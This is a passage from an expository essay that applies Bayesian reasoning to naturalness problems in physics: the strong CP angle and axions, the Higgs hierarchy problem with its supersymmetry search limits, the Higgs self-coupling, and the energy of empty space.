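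The next experiments aim for a sensitivity of about $10^{-27}$ e·cm. *Community input to the European Strategy on particle physics* (2025) lists one of them, n2EDM in Switzerland, as starting to take data. Another, TUCAN in Canada, is building a source that should supply about a hundred times as many usable neutrons, according to *Neutron EDM Experiment with an Advanced Ultracold Neutron Source at TRIUMF* (2025). If the angle is small by accident, these experiments have about a 94% chance of detecting a dipole moment under the uniform prior and about a 4% chance under the log-uniform prior.

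### What could force the angle to zero

The energy of empty space in QCD depends on the angle. If we include only the two lightest quarks, the relation is

$$E(\bar\theta) = -f_\pi^2 m_\pi^2 \sqrt{1 - \frac{4 m_u m_d}{(m_u + m_d)^2}\,\sin^2\frac{\bar\theta}{2}}$$

where $m_u$ and $m_d$ are the masses of the up and down quarks, $m_\pi$ is the pion's mass and $f_\pi$ is a constant that physicists get from the pion's decay.

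If the up quark had no mass, the angle would drop out of this formula and every other prediction, because physicists could redefine the up quark's field to absorb any value of θ, and there would be no mass for a phase to appear in. This explanation requires $m_u = 0$, which nobody could test for a long time. Physicists had inferred the quark masses from the masses of pions and kaons, where the down and strange quarks together can have the same effect as a small up-quark mass. Grid calculations eventually resolved the ambiguity. They give the up quark a mass of about 2.2 MeV, more than twenty standard errors from zero, so this explanation is wrong.

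Roberto Peccei and Helen Quinn proposed another explanation in 1977. The energy in the formula is lowest when the angle is zero. In ordinary QCD the angle is fixed and can't move to the lowest energy. Peccei and Quinn added a symmetry that turns it into a field, which can change:

$$\bar\theta_{\text{eff}} = \bar\theta + \frac{a}{f_a}$$

Here $a$ is the new field and $f_a$ is the energy at which the new symmetry breaks. The field settles where the total angle is zero, whatever the original angle was. In 1978 Steven Weinberg and Frank Wilczek each pointed out that the field must come with a new particle, the axion. Its mass is inversely proportional to $f_a$ and is about 6 millionths of an electronvolt if $f_a$ is $10^{12}$ GeV.

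Other physicists suppose that the laws of nature respect either CP symmetry or mirror symmetry at very high energies. Either operation turns an angle of $\bar\theta$ into $-\bar\theta$, so a theory that respects it must have an angle of zero or half a circle. The symmetry must then break at lower energies, because the weak force violates both. It is hard to produce the large phase in the weak force without also producing a strong-force angle. Ann Nelson and Stephen Barr designed a way to do this to a first approximation with extra quarks, though quantum corrections generally bring back a small angle. Such theories predict new heavy particles, and some allow a dipole moment just below the present limit. But the particles may be too heavy for any collider, and Benabou and colleagues note that only the axion has to be light enough to observe.

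None of these theories automatically gets the full Bayes factor of 30 billion. Ai argues that a solution shouldn't replace one unexplained small number with another, and the axion could do that. Many physicists expect gravity to violate the Peccei–Quinn symmetry slightly, which would pull the axion field away from zero. Suppose $f_a$ is $10^{12}$ GeV and gravity adds terms to the equations that contain powers of the new field, divided by powers of the Planck mass. By a rough estimate, every term up to about the twelfth power would have to be missing or extremely weak to keep the angle below $10^{-10}$. Theorists have designed axion models with extra symmetries that remove these terms, but a physicist should account for the added assumptions in her prior.

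### The axion after its first failure

In the original version of the theory, the new symmetry broke at about the energy associated with the Higgs field, roughly 250 GeV. This would have made the axion fairly easy to detect. Experimenters looked for it in the decays of kaons and the J/ψ, among other places, and ruled out this version within a few years.

Theorists responded by raising $f_a$ far above 250 GeV, which makes the axion lighter and its interactions weaker. They called this version the "invisible axion". *Screams for Explanation* recounts this history and notes that there is still no evidence for the particle.

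Revising a theory after a failed test is suspicious if the only purpose is to save the theory. This revision is easier to justify because Peccei and Quinn's mechanism works at any value of the free parameter $f_a$. The test ruled out only 250 GeV, which the first version used because physicists already knew of that energy and didn't have to assume a new one.

But the failure should still have lowered credence in the axion. Suppose a physicist in 1978 gave the axion a credence of 20%, with half of that for the original version. After the test, she should give the axion about 11%. It would be a mistake to stay at 20% because a new version was available, since her 20% already included that version.

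The failure has less effect on the broader argument that some mechanism forces the angle to zero. Suppose 30% of the credence in such mechanisms had gone to the original axion and 20% to a massless up quark. Ruling out both would halve the Bayes factor from 30 billion to 15 billion, which is still strong evidence that something is missing from the theory. But the broader claim is hard to refute, because theorists can always suggest another mechanism. The charm quark was easier to test, because the kaon masses indicated an energy by which it had to appear, whereas a strong-force angle of zero indicates no such energy.

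Axions from the revised theory would be very hard to detect, though not impossible. If $f_a$ were below about $10^8$ GeV, axions would have carried so much energy out of the supernova of 1987 that its burst of neutrinos would have been noticeably shorter. Above that limit, the early universe could have produced enough axions to account for dark matter. This counts somewhat in the axion's favour, because its inventors were not trying to explain dark matter. In a strong magnetic field, an axion can turn into a microwave photon, which experimenters try to detect with a metal cavity tuned to the right frequency.

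Because nobody knows the axion's mass, experimenters have to search one narrow band of frequencies after another. By 2025, ADMX, an experiment in Seattle, had searched masses of roughly 3 to 5 millionths of an electronvolt with enough sensitivity to detect the axions predicted by some of the standard models, provided that axions make up the dark matter. It found none. If $f_a$ has a log-uniform prior between $10^8$ and $10^{19}$ GeV, that band contains only about 2% of the probability, so the result should hardly change anyone's credence in axions. In September 2026 Ai still described the strong CP problem as a major open question.

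### Does the angle belong to the laws or to the universe's state?

Kaplan, Melia and Rajendran (2025), in *What can solve the Strong CP problem?*, argue that only an axion or something like it can solve the problem. They say that θ is a property of the quantum state our universe happens to be in, not a parameter in the laws of physics.

They compare it to a world in which excited hydrogen atoms can't emit light and so never lose their energy. Physicists there would expect to find atoms in many states, some of them round and others not. If every atom turned out to be round, they couldn't explain it by requiring the laws to be the same in all directions. The laws already were, and they still allowed atoms of other shapes. In the same way, Kaplan and colleagues argue, a law that respects CP still allows states with any θ. Fine-tuning doesn't help either, because the phases of the quark masses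 would have to match the result of a random quantum event. An axion would work because it cancels the angle whatever it is. (They count the massless up quark as a hidden axion, with a known particle called the η′ in the axion's role.)

Kuchimanchi (2025), in *Parity solves the Strong CP problem*, replies that no physical process connects states with different values of the angle θ, so our universe has one value. *Strong CP Phase and Parity in the Hamiltonian Formalism* (2025) starts from the same kind of equations as Kaplan and colleagues. It requires that the mirror image of every possible state of our universe also be a possible state of our universe, and finds that θ must then be zero or half a circle. Benabou and colleagues reach the same result for theories in which mirror symmetry is part of the structure of space-time, as it can be in string theory.

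The two sides agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about what counts as a single theory. Kaplan and colleagues treat different values of θ as different states that one universe could have been in, while their critics treat them as different theories, which lets a symmetry rule out all but two of the values. The critics have at least shown that a symmetry can do this if it applies to the whole quantum theory and not just to the equation for how states change.

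If Kaplan and colleagues are right, the argument for a missing theory becomes stronger in one respect. A random event would have selected θ, so the probabilities of its possible values would be real chances, not just expressions of ignorance. But those chances would depend on the state of the early universe, which nobody knows. Kaplan and colleagues assume this state was a typical mixture of all values of θ.

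### Two ways to deny the problem

Hossenfelder doesn't accept that a small angle needs an explanation. She objects, as she does for other constants, that nobody knows the probability distribution. That objection is weaker here than for most constants, because the angle has a limited range and the phase in the weak force gives some idea of what to expect. In *Screams for Explanation*, she also counts the strong CP problem as one of three failures of naturalness, along with the Higgs mass and the energy of empty space. That seems premature. The original axion failed, but the argument from the small angle didn't predict which mechanism was right or how heavy its particles would be.

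Wen-Yuan Ai, Juan Cruz, Björn Garbrecht and Carlos Tamarit went further in 2021, arguing that the angle has no physical effect. Physicists have to let the volume of space-time grow to infinity and also add up the contributions from every number of twists $Q$. Ai and his co-authors say that the volume must become infinite first. If it does, the angle disappears from all predictions, and the neutron has no dipole moment from this source whatever the value of $\bar\theta$.

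Benabou and colleagues test this reasoning on a problem that physicists can solve exactly, a particle of mass $m$ moving around a ring. In suitable units, its possible energies are

$$E_n = \frac{1}{2m}\left(n - \frac{\theta}{2\pi}\right)^2$$

where $n$ is any whole number. The energies clearly depend on θ, and physicists can produce this effect by passing a magnetic field through the middle of a ring of wire. The number of times the particle goes around corresponds to the number of twists, and elapsed time corresponds to volume. If we let the time become infinite before adding up the turns, we find that the lowest energy doesn't respond to θ at all, which is wrong. If we add up the turns first, we get the right answer.

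They also point to the η′, which has a mass of about 957 MeV. A well-tested approximate relation connects this mass to how strongly the gluon field's energy responds to θ. Without this response, the η′ would be far lighter.

Ai's second argument concerns how physicists construct the possible states of the gluon field. The standard construction requires certain transformations of the field to become constant at large distances. Ai quotes the physicist Roman Jackiw, who conceded that "in the end we must recognize it as an assumption". Ai and his co-authors argue that without this condition, the strong force has to respect CP. Benabou and colleagues reject this argument too, and work through a simplified theory of electromagnetism in one dimension of space where the angle has clear effects. The case that the angle has a real effect looks much stronger, because it rests on several independent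 calculations and the measured mass of the η′.

Even a small chance that the denial is right greatly lowers the Bayes factor. If the angle has no effect, the known theory already predicts that the neutron has no dipole moment. A physicist who thinks the denial has a 1% chance of being right must therefore give this result a probability of at least 1% under the known theory. The Bayes factor for a new mechanism is then at most 100, not 30 billion, however close to zero the angle is measured to be.

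Measurements could refute the claim that the angle has no physical effects. A non-zero angle would give neutrons, protons and various nuclei electric dipole moments in particular proportions, and most other sources of CP violation would produce different proportions. If experimenters found the proportions expected from the angle, they would know that it has physical effects and isn't exactly zero.

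## The Higgs boson's mass and the particles that did not appear

The Higgs boson has a mass of 125.2 GeV, about $10^{-17}$ of the Planck mass. It is the only known elementary particle without spin, and Weisskopf found in 1939 that the corrections to the mass of such particles do not cancel. Physicists therefore applied the cutoff argument, which had worked for the charm quark, and expected new particles at around 1,000 GeV, or 1 TeV. Searches at the Large Hadron Collider have now gone well past that energy and found none.

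### A cancellation to more than thirty digits

Susskind (1978), in *Dynamics of Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in the Weinberg Salam Theory*, gave the problem its modern form. As with the charged pion, the correction to the squared mass grows with the square of the cutoff. Susskind set the cutoff at the Planck energy, $10^{19}$ GeV, and the light mass at 1 GeV. The uncorrected squared mass and the correction must then cancel to 38 decimal places. Without this cancellation, the mass would be near $10^{19}$ GeV. Physicists call the need for such precise cancellation the hierarchy problem.

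The number of digits varies with the mass one puts in. Wells quotes one part in $10^{36}$, while Dimopoulos (2026), in *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980–2000*, quotes one part in $10^{34}$, which is roughly what the measured Higgs mass gives. (These figures are for the squared mass, so they have about twice as many digits as figures for the mass itself.)

Susskind's solution was technicolor, a theory in which new particles, bound together by a new strong force, replace the elementary Higgs boson. The low energy arises in the same way as the proton's small mass.

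*Quantified Naturalness from Bayesian Statistics* (Fichet, 2012) compares two ways to get a small ratio $\delta$. If $\delta = 1 - \theta$, a ratio of $10^{-16}$ requires $\theta$ to equal 1 to sixteen digits. If $\delta = e^{-\theta}$, then $\theta$ only has to be about 37, and raising it by 1% lowers the ratio by only about a third. Technicolor produces a ratio of this exponential kind, and it predicted a family of new particles at 1 to 3 TeV. But physicists struggled to extend it to explain the masses of quarks and electrons without also predicting rare decays that experiments ruled out.

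### Two kinds of tuning

Dimopoulos recalls that around 1979 Steven Weinberg sent a few friends a preprint arguing that the hierarchy problem was an illusion. Calculations of quantum corrections give infinite results unless physicists use some method to keep them finite. They can impose a cutoff, or they can calculate in slightly fewer than four dimensions, which leaves no term that grows with the square of a cutoff. But Weinberg realised that any very heavy particles would still affect the Higgs mass, so he withdrew the preprint and asked his friends to tear up their copies.

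Wells divides the hierarchy problem along the same line. He calls the tuning against a cutoff, as in Susskind's argument, the intrinsic problem. This tuning may be an artefact of the calculation, since it depends on the cutoff. Even Kenneth Wilson, who had explained the problem to Susskind, disavowed it in 2004.

The extrinsic problem is the tuning against real heavy particles. If the Higgs boson interacts with particles of masses $M_X$ and $M_Y$, its own mass might be given by

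$$m_H^2 = M_X^2 - M_Y^2$$

Grand unified theories, which combine the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces into one, typically contain particles with masses of about $10^{16}$ GeV. With masses that large, the two terms must agree to about 28 digits. Wells compares this to finding two galaxies of similar size whose numbers of stars differ by an amount many powers of ten smaller than the numbers themselves, which would astonish us.

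The known particles alone don't create an extrinsic problem, at least if we ignore gravity, because none of them is heavy enough. Wells therefore needs three premises to reach his paradox:

1. Just below the Planck energy, nature follows an ordinary particle theory, with three dimensions of space and the familiar kinds of symmetry.
2. Some process selected the theory's parameters without regard to their effects at low energies.
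3. The theory contains many undiscovered particles, some of them nearly as heavy as the Planck mass.

Together they imply that the Higgs boson should be enormously heavier than it is. The second premise is stronger than necessary, because probabilities can also express ignorance.

For the third, Wells cites dark matter, the masses of neutrinos and the excess of matter over antimatter, which all seem to require new particles. These particles need not be heavy, though. *The Higgs boson, naturalness, and the Universe* (Shaposhnikov, 2026) describes a theory that accounts for all three phenomena with three new neutral particles, whose masses could be anywhere from a fraction of an electronvolt to $10^{15}$ GeV.

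Shaposhnikov also denies that heavy particles create a physical tuning. A theory uses a few measured numbers to predict many others. Nobody can measure the Higgs boson's "starting" mass and the correction to it separately, so a cancellation between them has no physical meaning. He and others have developed a method of calculation that uses only finite, measurable quantities, and the huge numbers never appear in it. He knows of no publication that challenges this. *Natural Higgs Mass from Power-Law Running* (Choi, 2026) also removes the cancellation. It uses a squared mass that grows in proportion to the square of the energy of the process, so it is large at high energies and small at low ones.

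These methods show that a physicist who takes the Higgs mass as an input never has to cancel anything. But Wells asks what we should expect if a theory of heavier particles determines the Higgs mass. Someone who knew only $M_X$ and $M_Y$ would expect a heavy Higgs boson, however she organised the calculation. Shaposhnikov answers that nothing guarantees the Higgs mass is calculable, and that there is no unique way to say which parameters are more fundamental. So the dispute is again about whether to assign the prior to two large quantities or to their small difference.

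### Fowlie's two models

Fowlie makes the argument quantitative with a deliberately simple calculation. He represents the weak scale, the energy around which the W, Z and Higgs masses lie, by a Z mass $M_Z$ of about 100 GeV, and takes the Planck scale $\Lambda$ as $10^{18}$ GeV. Each model has one unknown parameter, $\mu$:

$$\text{Without corrections: } M_Z^2 = \mu^2 \qquad\qquad \text{With corrections: } M_Z^2 = \Lambda^2 - \mu^2$$

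In both models he gives $\mu$ the same log-uniform prior.

We can compare the two models by how much $\mu$ can vary while the Z mass stays between 100 and 101 GeV. Without corrections, $\mu$ can vary by 1%. With corrections, $\mu^2$ must stay within a range about 200 GeV² wide near $10^{36}$ GeV², so $\mu$ can vary by only about one part in $10^{34}$. Under a log-uniform prior, the probability of a Z mass in this interval is proportional to the fractional range of $\mu$, so the observed weak scale favours the model without corrections by about $10^{32}$ to 1.

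Fowlie then tries two ways to remove this factor. The first is to give $\mu$ a much wider range in the model without corrections, which dilutes that model's prediction. But if $\mu$ spans 10 orders of magnitude in the corrected model, it would have to span about $10^{33}$ orders of magnitude in the uncorrected one. The second is to concentrate the prior in the corrected model around the value that gives the right answer. This works only if the peak is extraordinarily narrow, and nothing in the model justifies such a peak.

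Changing the prior in both models at once has a larger effect:

| Prior for $\mu$ in both models | Bayes factor for the model without corrections |
|---|---|
| Log-uniform | $10^{32}$ |
| Uniform in $\mu$ | $10^{16}$ |
| Uniform in $\mu^2$ | 1 |

The prior in the last row is an ordinary choice, because the equations contain $\mu^2$ rather than $\mu$. It removes the corrected model's disadvantage, but Fowlie points out that both models then predict a Z mass near the Planck scale, and each gives a mass below 100 GeV a probability of only about $10^{-32}$. The corrected model does no better than before in absolute terms, and its rival now does just as badly. A third theory that forced the weak scale to be low would do better than either.

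The calculation compares two equations, neither of which contains superpartners, extra dimensions or any other mechanism. The model without corrections represents every theory in which Planck-scale corrections don't reach the weak scale, and if Shaposhnikov is right, the standard model is one of those theories. The factor of $10^{32}$ would then support his reading of the standard model as much as it supports a replacement. If a physicist gives his reading a credence of 10%, the standard model predicts a light weak scale at least a tenth as well as the favoured model does, so the Bayes factor for a replacement cannot exceed 10.

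### What the replacements predicted

Supersymmetry became the most popular replacement. The partner that it gives each known particle differs from it in spin by half a unit. The top quark makes the largest contribution to the Higgs mass, and its partner, the top squark, contributes with the opposite sign. What remains is roughly

$$\Delta m_H^2 \sim \frac{y_t^2}{16\pi^2}\,\tilde m^2$$

where $y_t$, which is close to 1, measures how strongly the top quark interacts with the Higgs field, and $\tilde m$ measures how much heavier the partners are. If $\tilde m$ is at most about 1 TeV, nothing large has to cancel. New particles at higher energies don't spoil this, because they come with partners too.

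Supersymmetry also had a success that did not depend on a small number. In 1981 Dimopoulos and his colleagues calculated how the strengths of the three forces change with energy if superpartners exist. Unification required a relation for the weak mixing angle, which relates the weak and electromagnetic forces, that differed by about 10% from the one required without supersymmetry. The data at the time slightly favoured the theory without supersymmetry. By 1991 much more precise measurements agreed with the supersymmetric prediction, and the three strengths met near $2 \times 10^{16}$ GeV to within a few percent. Dimopoulos admits that many of his generation took this as confirmation when it was only a suggestion.

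Another idea, from 1998, lowers the Planck scale. Gravity might be as strong as the other forces at an energy $M_D$ of about 1 TeV but look weak because it spreads into $n$ extra dimensions of size $R$:

$$M_{\rm Pl}^2 \sim R^n M_D^{2+n}$$

With two extra dimensions, their size $R$ would be a millimetre or two. At the end of the 1980s, laboratory tests of Newton's law of gravity had not ruled this out, because the best of them had gone down only to about two centimetres. The theory replaces one puzzle with another, since nobody knows why the extra dimensions would be so large.

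A related theory from 1999 uses one strongly curved, or "warped", extra dimension. The warping multiplies masses by $e^{-\pi k r}$, where $k$ measures the curvature and $r$ the size of the dimension. If $kr$ is 12, this factor is about $4 \times 10^{-17}$, so $kr$ doesn't have to be very large or very small to produce the gap between the Planck scale and the weak scale.

### What the collider has ruled out

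ATLAS and CMS, the two general-purpose detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, have looked for all of these particles. According to *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025), CMS has excluded gluinos, the partners of the particles that carry the strong force, up to 2.35 TeV, and top squarks up to 1.45 TeV. ATLAS's *Search for direct pair production of top squarks in pp collisions* (2026), which includes collisions from 2022 and 2023, excluded top squarks up to 1.06 TeV using only events with two electrons or muons. In *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production* (November 2026), CMS excluded charginos, partners of the W and the Higgs, up to 1.12 TeV, and the partners of electrons and muons up to 700 GeV.

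Each limit is the highest mass that the experiment excludes under favourable assumptions about how the particle decays. If a top squark is only slightly heavier than the particles it decays into, the decay leaves little energy to detect, and the new CMS limit falls to between 500 and 540 GeV. The limits can also be too low. *Shortcomings of the squark simplified model* (2026) finds that the limit on squarks in general rises above 2.4 TeV if the gluino is at most about three times as heavy as they are. Some versions of supersymmetry let the lightest superpartner decay into ordinary particles, which removes the missing energy that most searches rely on. ATLAS has tested many of these versions too. Its *Reinterpretation of searches for supersymmetry in models with variable R-parity-violating coupling strength* (2026) excludes gluinos up to 2.6 TeV if the lightest superpartner lives for a hundredth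 of a nanosecond, and up to 2.3 TeV if it lives for 100 nanoseconds.

Searches at the collider have found no evidence of extra dimensions either. If gravity became strong near 1 TeV, the collider could produce microscopic black holes. ATLAS's *Search for high-mass resonances in photon-jet final states* (2026) rules out those that decay into a photon and a spray of other particles, up to a threshold of 7.5 TeV for large extra dimensions and 5.3 TeV for a warped one. A warped dimension should also produce heavy copies of the gluon, and CMS's *Search for new particles decaying into top quark-antiquark pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2026) excludes them from 0.5 to 5.5 TeV.

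Superpartners heavier than these limits could still exist, but they would bring back some tuning. In *The Super-Composite Higgs*, Agashe, Giudice and colleagues (2026) estimate that with a top squark at 1.2 TeV, the Higgs mass requires a cancellation to about 2% if the superpartners get their masses from physics at around 100 TeV. If those masses originate near $10^{16}$ GeV, the figure is 0.3%, because the correction builds up over a wider range of energies. The percentages are inversely proportional to the square of the top squark's mass, so the stricter CMS limit of 1.45 TeV lowers them to about 1.4% and 0.2%.

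### Large and little hierarchies

Physicists call the remaining gap between the weak scale and the superpartner masses the little hierarchy problem, to distinguish it from the large one between the weak scale and the Planck scale. In his earlier paper, Fowlie argues that people who gave up on naturalness after the first collider results had confused the two. A cancellation to 1% is minor compared with the cancellation to $10^{-32}$ that supersymmetry removes. After the collider's first run, he still favored a simple version of supersymmetry over the standard model by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

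The failure to find superpartners should still have lowered a physicist's credence in supersymmetry, by an amount that depends on the masses she expected them to have. Suppose that before the collider started she gave supersymmetry a credence of 50%, already taking the small weak scale into account. Suppose also that all superpartner masses are roughly equal and above 0.1 TeV, that the collider would have found any superpartners below 2 TeV, and that she was sure it would find none if supersymmetry was false.

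| Her expectation for the superpartner mass | Chance of finding nothing | Credence in supersymmetry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform from 0.1 to 1,000 TeV | 67% | 40% |
| Log-uniform from 0.1 to 3 TeV | 12% | 11% |
| Chance of exceeding $m$ falls as $1/m^2$ | 0.25% | 0.25% |

Wells offers an explanation for the first row. He thinks the popular figure of 1 TeV came from asking at what mass physicists would begin to feel uneasy about tuning. If they had asked instead above what mass the tuning would surely be too great to occur in nature, they might have said 1,000 TeV, far beyond the collider's reach.

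The last row follows from the fine-tuning argument. If superpartners have mass $m$, the chance that the weak scale is as low as it is is roughly $(0.1\text{ TeV}/m)^2$. Someone who starts with a log-uniform prior for $m$ and then learns the weak scale should expect superpartners close to 0.1 TeV, with only a 1 in 400 chance that their mass is above 2 TeV. So the physicists who took tuning most seriously should have lost the most confidence in supersymmetry when none appeared.

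A factor of 400 barely reduces an advantage of $10^{32}$, so Fowlie is right about the comparison he makes. But the standard model with real Planck-scale corrections is not the only alternative to supersymmetry. Suppose a physicist initially gave supersymmetry a probability of 99% and gave 1% to a standard model whose corrections aren't physical. By the reasoning in the last row, she should now give the second theory about 80%. Fowlie would give that theory a much lower initial probability, because he thinks a final theory leaves us without a usable prior for its parameters. That is a real difficulty, but it doesn't seem to justify near-certainty that the theory is false.

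He also says that no experiment can falsify naturalness, because it is just probability theory. A hundred heads in a row would make us doubt the coin, not the rules of probability. No experiment can falsify Bayes' rule, but the prediction of new particles near 1 TeV also relied on assumptions about which corrections are physical and which parameters are independent, and those assumptions can be wrong.

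The effect of the null result on an unlisted theory is less obvious. Suppose our physicist starts with 60% in the named natural theories together, 30% in an unlisted theory, and 10% in the standard model without physical corrections. She gives finding nothing a chance of 5% under the named theories, 50% under an unlisted one, and 100% under the standard model. Afterwards her credences are about 11%, 54%, and 36%. Her credence in an unlisted theory nearly doubles only because the result counts so heavily against the named theories, since it also favors the standard model over an unlisted theory by 2 to 1.

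### Giving up the argument, accepting some tuning, or changing a premise

Shaposhnikov would abandon the argument. He notes that no high-energy experiment has supported it and that it fails for the energy of empty space. He therefore sees no reason to expect new particles just above the weak scale. He prefers to find out how much the known theory, with his three extra particles, can explain up to the Planck scale.

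*What Naturalness Measures* describes the view of the philosopher Porter Williams, who thinks naturalness is essentially an expectation that physics at low energies does not depend on the details at high energies. That expectation has a good record and a basis in quantum field theory. If it fails for the Higgs boson, physicists have learned something surprising about the structure of their theories, and can't blame the failure on a mistaken preference for tidy numbers.

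Agashe and colleagues accept some tuning. They find it remarkable that supersymmetry can explain fifteen powers of ten even if it can't explain the last one, and they leave open whether the last one is an accident, a selection effect or a flaw in current models. Their own theory combines supersymmetry with a composite Higgs boson. It predicts squarks lighter than about 10 TeV, which a proposed larger collider could find, and an electric dipole moment of the electron that future experiments could measure. Because experiments could contradict these predictions, the theory does more than move the expected particles to higher masses.

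Dimopoulos is willing to accept far more tuning. In split supersymmetry, which he helped to propose in 2004, the squarks can be extremely heavy, and the Higgs mass is finely tuned. The partners of the force-carrying particles and of the Higgs boson stay light, and because these partners make the strengths of the forces meet, the theory keeps the success of 1991. He explains the tuning by a selection effect among a vast number of universes. The argument, which Agrawal, Barr, Donoghue and Seckel published in 1998, is that a much higher weak scale would leave no variety of atomic nuclei, and so no observers. Dimopoulos considers split supersymmetry the most likely explanation available, but Wells sees no obvious connection between a light Higgs boson and the existence of observers, even after years of attempts to find one.

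A selection effect changes Wells's second premise, because observers then see only parameters that have a particular effect at low energies. Supersymmetry and extra dimensions change the first. A theory called N-naturalness changes the third by adding more particles than expected. *Searching for the N-naturalness tower of neutrinos* (2026) explains that the theory supposes $N$ copies of the standard model, each with its own Higgs boson. Their squared-mass parameters are spread between $-\Lambda^2$ and $\Lambda^2$, where $\Lambda$ is here the cutoff, so neighbouring ones differ by about $\Lambda^2/N$. With a cutoff of 10 TeV and ten thousand copies, one copy should have a Higgs boson with a mass of around 100 GeV without any tuning. The theory still has to explain why our universe is filled with particles from that copy.

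Wells suspects that physicists may have to give up the assumption that physics at low energies is independent of physics at high energies. Some theories already link the two. In string theory, for example, a very small extra dimension can be physically equivalent to a very large one. So far these links have produced only speculative ideas about the Higgs mass.

### A second number near zero

The Higgs mass also determines how strongly Higgs bosons interact with one another. This strength, the self-coupling $\lambda$, is related to the mass by

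$$m_H^2 = 2\lambda v^2$$

where $v$, about 246 GeV, is the value of the Higgs field in empty space. The measured mass gives a self-coupling of about 0.13, which is unremarkable. But the self-coupling changes with energy. The top quark pulls it down as the energy rises, other particles push it up, and if the standard model holds all the way, the two effects leave it very close to zero near the Planck scale.

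If $\lambda$ becomes negative at high energies, the Higgs field has a second state with less energy than the present one, and empty space could eventually decay into it. Shaposhnikov says that even then the present state would last far longer than the current age of the universe. The measured masses, taken at face value, favour a negative $\lambda$. However, converting the top mass that experimenters report into the coupling used in the calculation introduces an uncertainty equivalent to about 1 GeV of top mass, which is enough to change the sign.

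Two groups predicted something like this before the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. In 1995 Colin Froggatt and Holger Nielsen assumed that the Higgs field has two states of equal energy, one of them near the Planck scale. They compared this to a mixture of ice and water, which stays at the melting point without anyone setting the temperature. The assumption requires both $\lambda$ and its rate of change to be almost zero near the Planck scale. These two conditions fix the masses of the top quark and the Higgs boson. Froggatt and Nielsen calculated 173 ± 5 GeV for the top quark, which experimenters had just discovered near that mass, and 135 ± 9 GeV for the Higgs boson.

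In 2010 Shaposhnikov and Christof Wetterich predicted a Higgs mass of 126 GeV, give or take a few GeV. They started from the hypothesis of asymptotic safety, in which the strength of gravity, measured in suitable units, settles to a constant at extremely high energies. Gravity would then drive $\lambda$ to zero above the Planck scale. They also had to assume that no new particles below that scale change how $\lambda$ runs.

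Earlier experiments had left a range of roughly 115 to 185 GeV for the Higgs mass. If every value in that range was equally likely and the second prediction had an error of 3 GeV, the measured 125.2 GeV favours that prediction by about 9 to 1. A similar estimate for Froggatt and Nielsen's prediction, using a log-uniform range from 65 to 1,000 GeV, gives about 8 to 1. We can't multiply the two ratios, because both predictions rely on the self-coupling vanishing near the Planck scale. Theorists also published dozens of other predictions of the Higgs mass, so one or two were likely to come close by luck.

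The near-zero value isn't very surprising in itself either. The standard model can hold up to the Planck scale only if the Higgs mass is below about 170 GeV, since otherwise the self-coupling grows without limit. The mass must also be above about 110 GeV, or empty space would already have decayed. The probability that a mass in this 60 GeV range falls within 3 GeV of the boundary between a stable and an unstable universe is about 10%. So even a theory that guaranteed such a mass would gain a Bayes factor of only about 10, compared with Fowlie's $10^{32}$ for the small weak scale.

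The two numbers also support opposite conclusions about new particles. The small Higgs mass led physicists to expect them near 1 TeV. But particles that interact with the Higgs boson generally change how $\lambda$ varies with energy, so if any exist at 1 TeV, the near-zero value of $\lambda$ at the Planck scale is an artefact of leaving them out of the calculation. Each failed search for superpartners therefore makes Shaposhnikov and Wetterich's assumption slightly more credible. Measuring the top quark's coupling more precisely would be a more direct test, because their prediction fails if $\lambda$ is clearly negative below the Planck scale.

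## The energy of empty space

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and the simplest explanation is that empty space contains energy. The observed acceleration requires about half a billionth of a joule per cubic metre, equivalent to the mass of three or four hydrogen atoms. Physicists can also estimate how much energy the known particles and fields should add to empty space. Their estimates exceed the measured value by at least 55 powers of ten, and the most famous by 120.

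People confuse three questions about the energy density of empty space: why it is not enormous, why it is not exactly zero, and why it is so close to the density of matter today. A good answer to one may not answer the others. For example, a symmetry that forced the energy to be zero would explain why it isn't enormous, but would conflict with the nonzero value that has been measured.

The energy of empty space is a useful test case because physicists had proposed two rival explanations before anyone measured its value, and only one of them allowed a value other than zero.

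### Why vacuum energy speeds up the expansion

Expansion thins out matter, but each new cubic metre of empty space contains as much energy as the old ones. If a box of empty space expands, the energy inside it grows, so something outside must have pulled on the walls and done work. Empty space therefore has negative pressure. In general relativity, pressure affects the expansion as well as density:

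$$\frac{\ddot a}{a} = -\frac{4\pi G}{3}\left(\rho + \frac{3p}{c^2}\right)$$

Here $a$ measures the size of the universe, $\ddot a$ is the acceleration of its growth, $\rho$ is the density and $p$ is the pressure. The pressure of empty space is $-\rho c^2$, so the bracket equals $-2\rho$ and the expansion accelerates. Matter has almost no pressure and slows the expansion. When both are present, the expansion accelerates once the density of vacuum energy is more than half that of matter, which happened about six billion years ago.

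Einstein's equations also allow a term called the cosmological constant, which has exactly the same effect. Astronomers can measure only the total of this term and the energy of the fields. If the fields contribute a huge amount, Einstein's term must cancel nearly all of it.

### Which assumptions give 55 and which give 120

A quantum field can vibrate at many frequencies. Each vibration has a minimum energy of $\frac{1}{2}\hbar\omega$, where $\omega$ is its frequency, even when no particles are present. If we add up these energies to a cutoff $M$, the total density is roughly $M^4$, in units where the speed of light and $\hbar$ equal 1. In the same units the measured density is the fourth power of about 0.0023 electronvolts, so the estimate is too large by a factor of

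$$\left(\frac{M}{0.0023 \text{ eV}}\right)^4$$

| Cutoff | What happens at that energy | Excess over the measured value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 GeV | Mass of the electron | $10^{33}$ |
| 100 GeV | Well-tested particle physics | $10^{55}$ |
| 1,000 GeV | Where many physicists expected superpartners | $10^{59}$ |
| $10^{16}$ GeV | Possible unification of three forces | $10^{111}$ |
| $10^{19}$ GeV | Planck energy | $10^{123}$ |

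Numerical factors can change these figures by a few powers of ten. *Why all these prejudices against a constant?* (Bianchi and Rovelli, 2010) gives 120 powers of ten for a cutoff at the Planck energy and 55 for a cutoff at 100 GeV. The figure of about 60 comes from supersymmetry, because superpartners at around 1,000 GeV would largely cancel the contributions from higher energies.

As with the Higgs mass, the cutoff may be only a device for calculation, but methods without one still give each particle a contribution that grows with the fourth power of its mass. The top quark, at 173 GeV, contributes the most, and the excess is again about 55 powers of ten. The excess of 120 powers of ten depends on trusting present theories up to the Planck energy, but the excess of 55 follows from particles already found, provided that their vacuum energy gravitates. This makes the problem harder to dismiss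 than the small Higgs mass. The known particles alone don't require a close cancellation in the Higgs mass, whereas even the electron's contribution to the vacuum energy has to cancel to about 33 digits.

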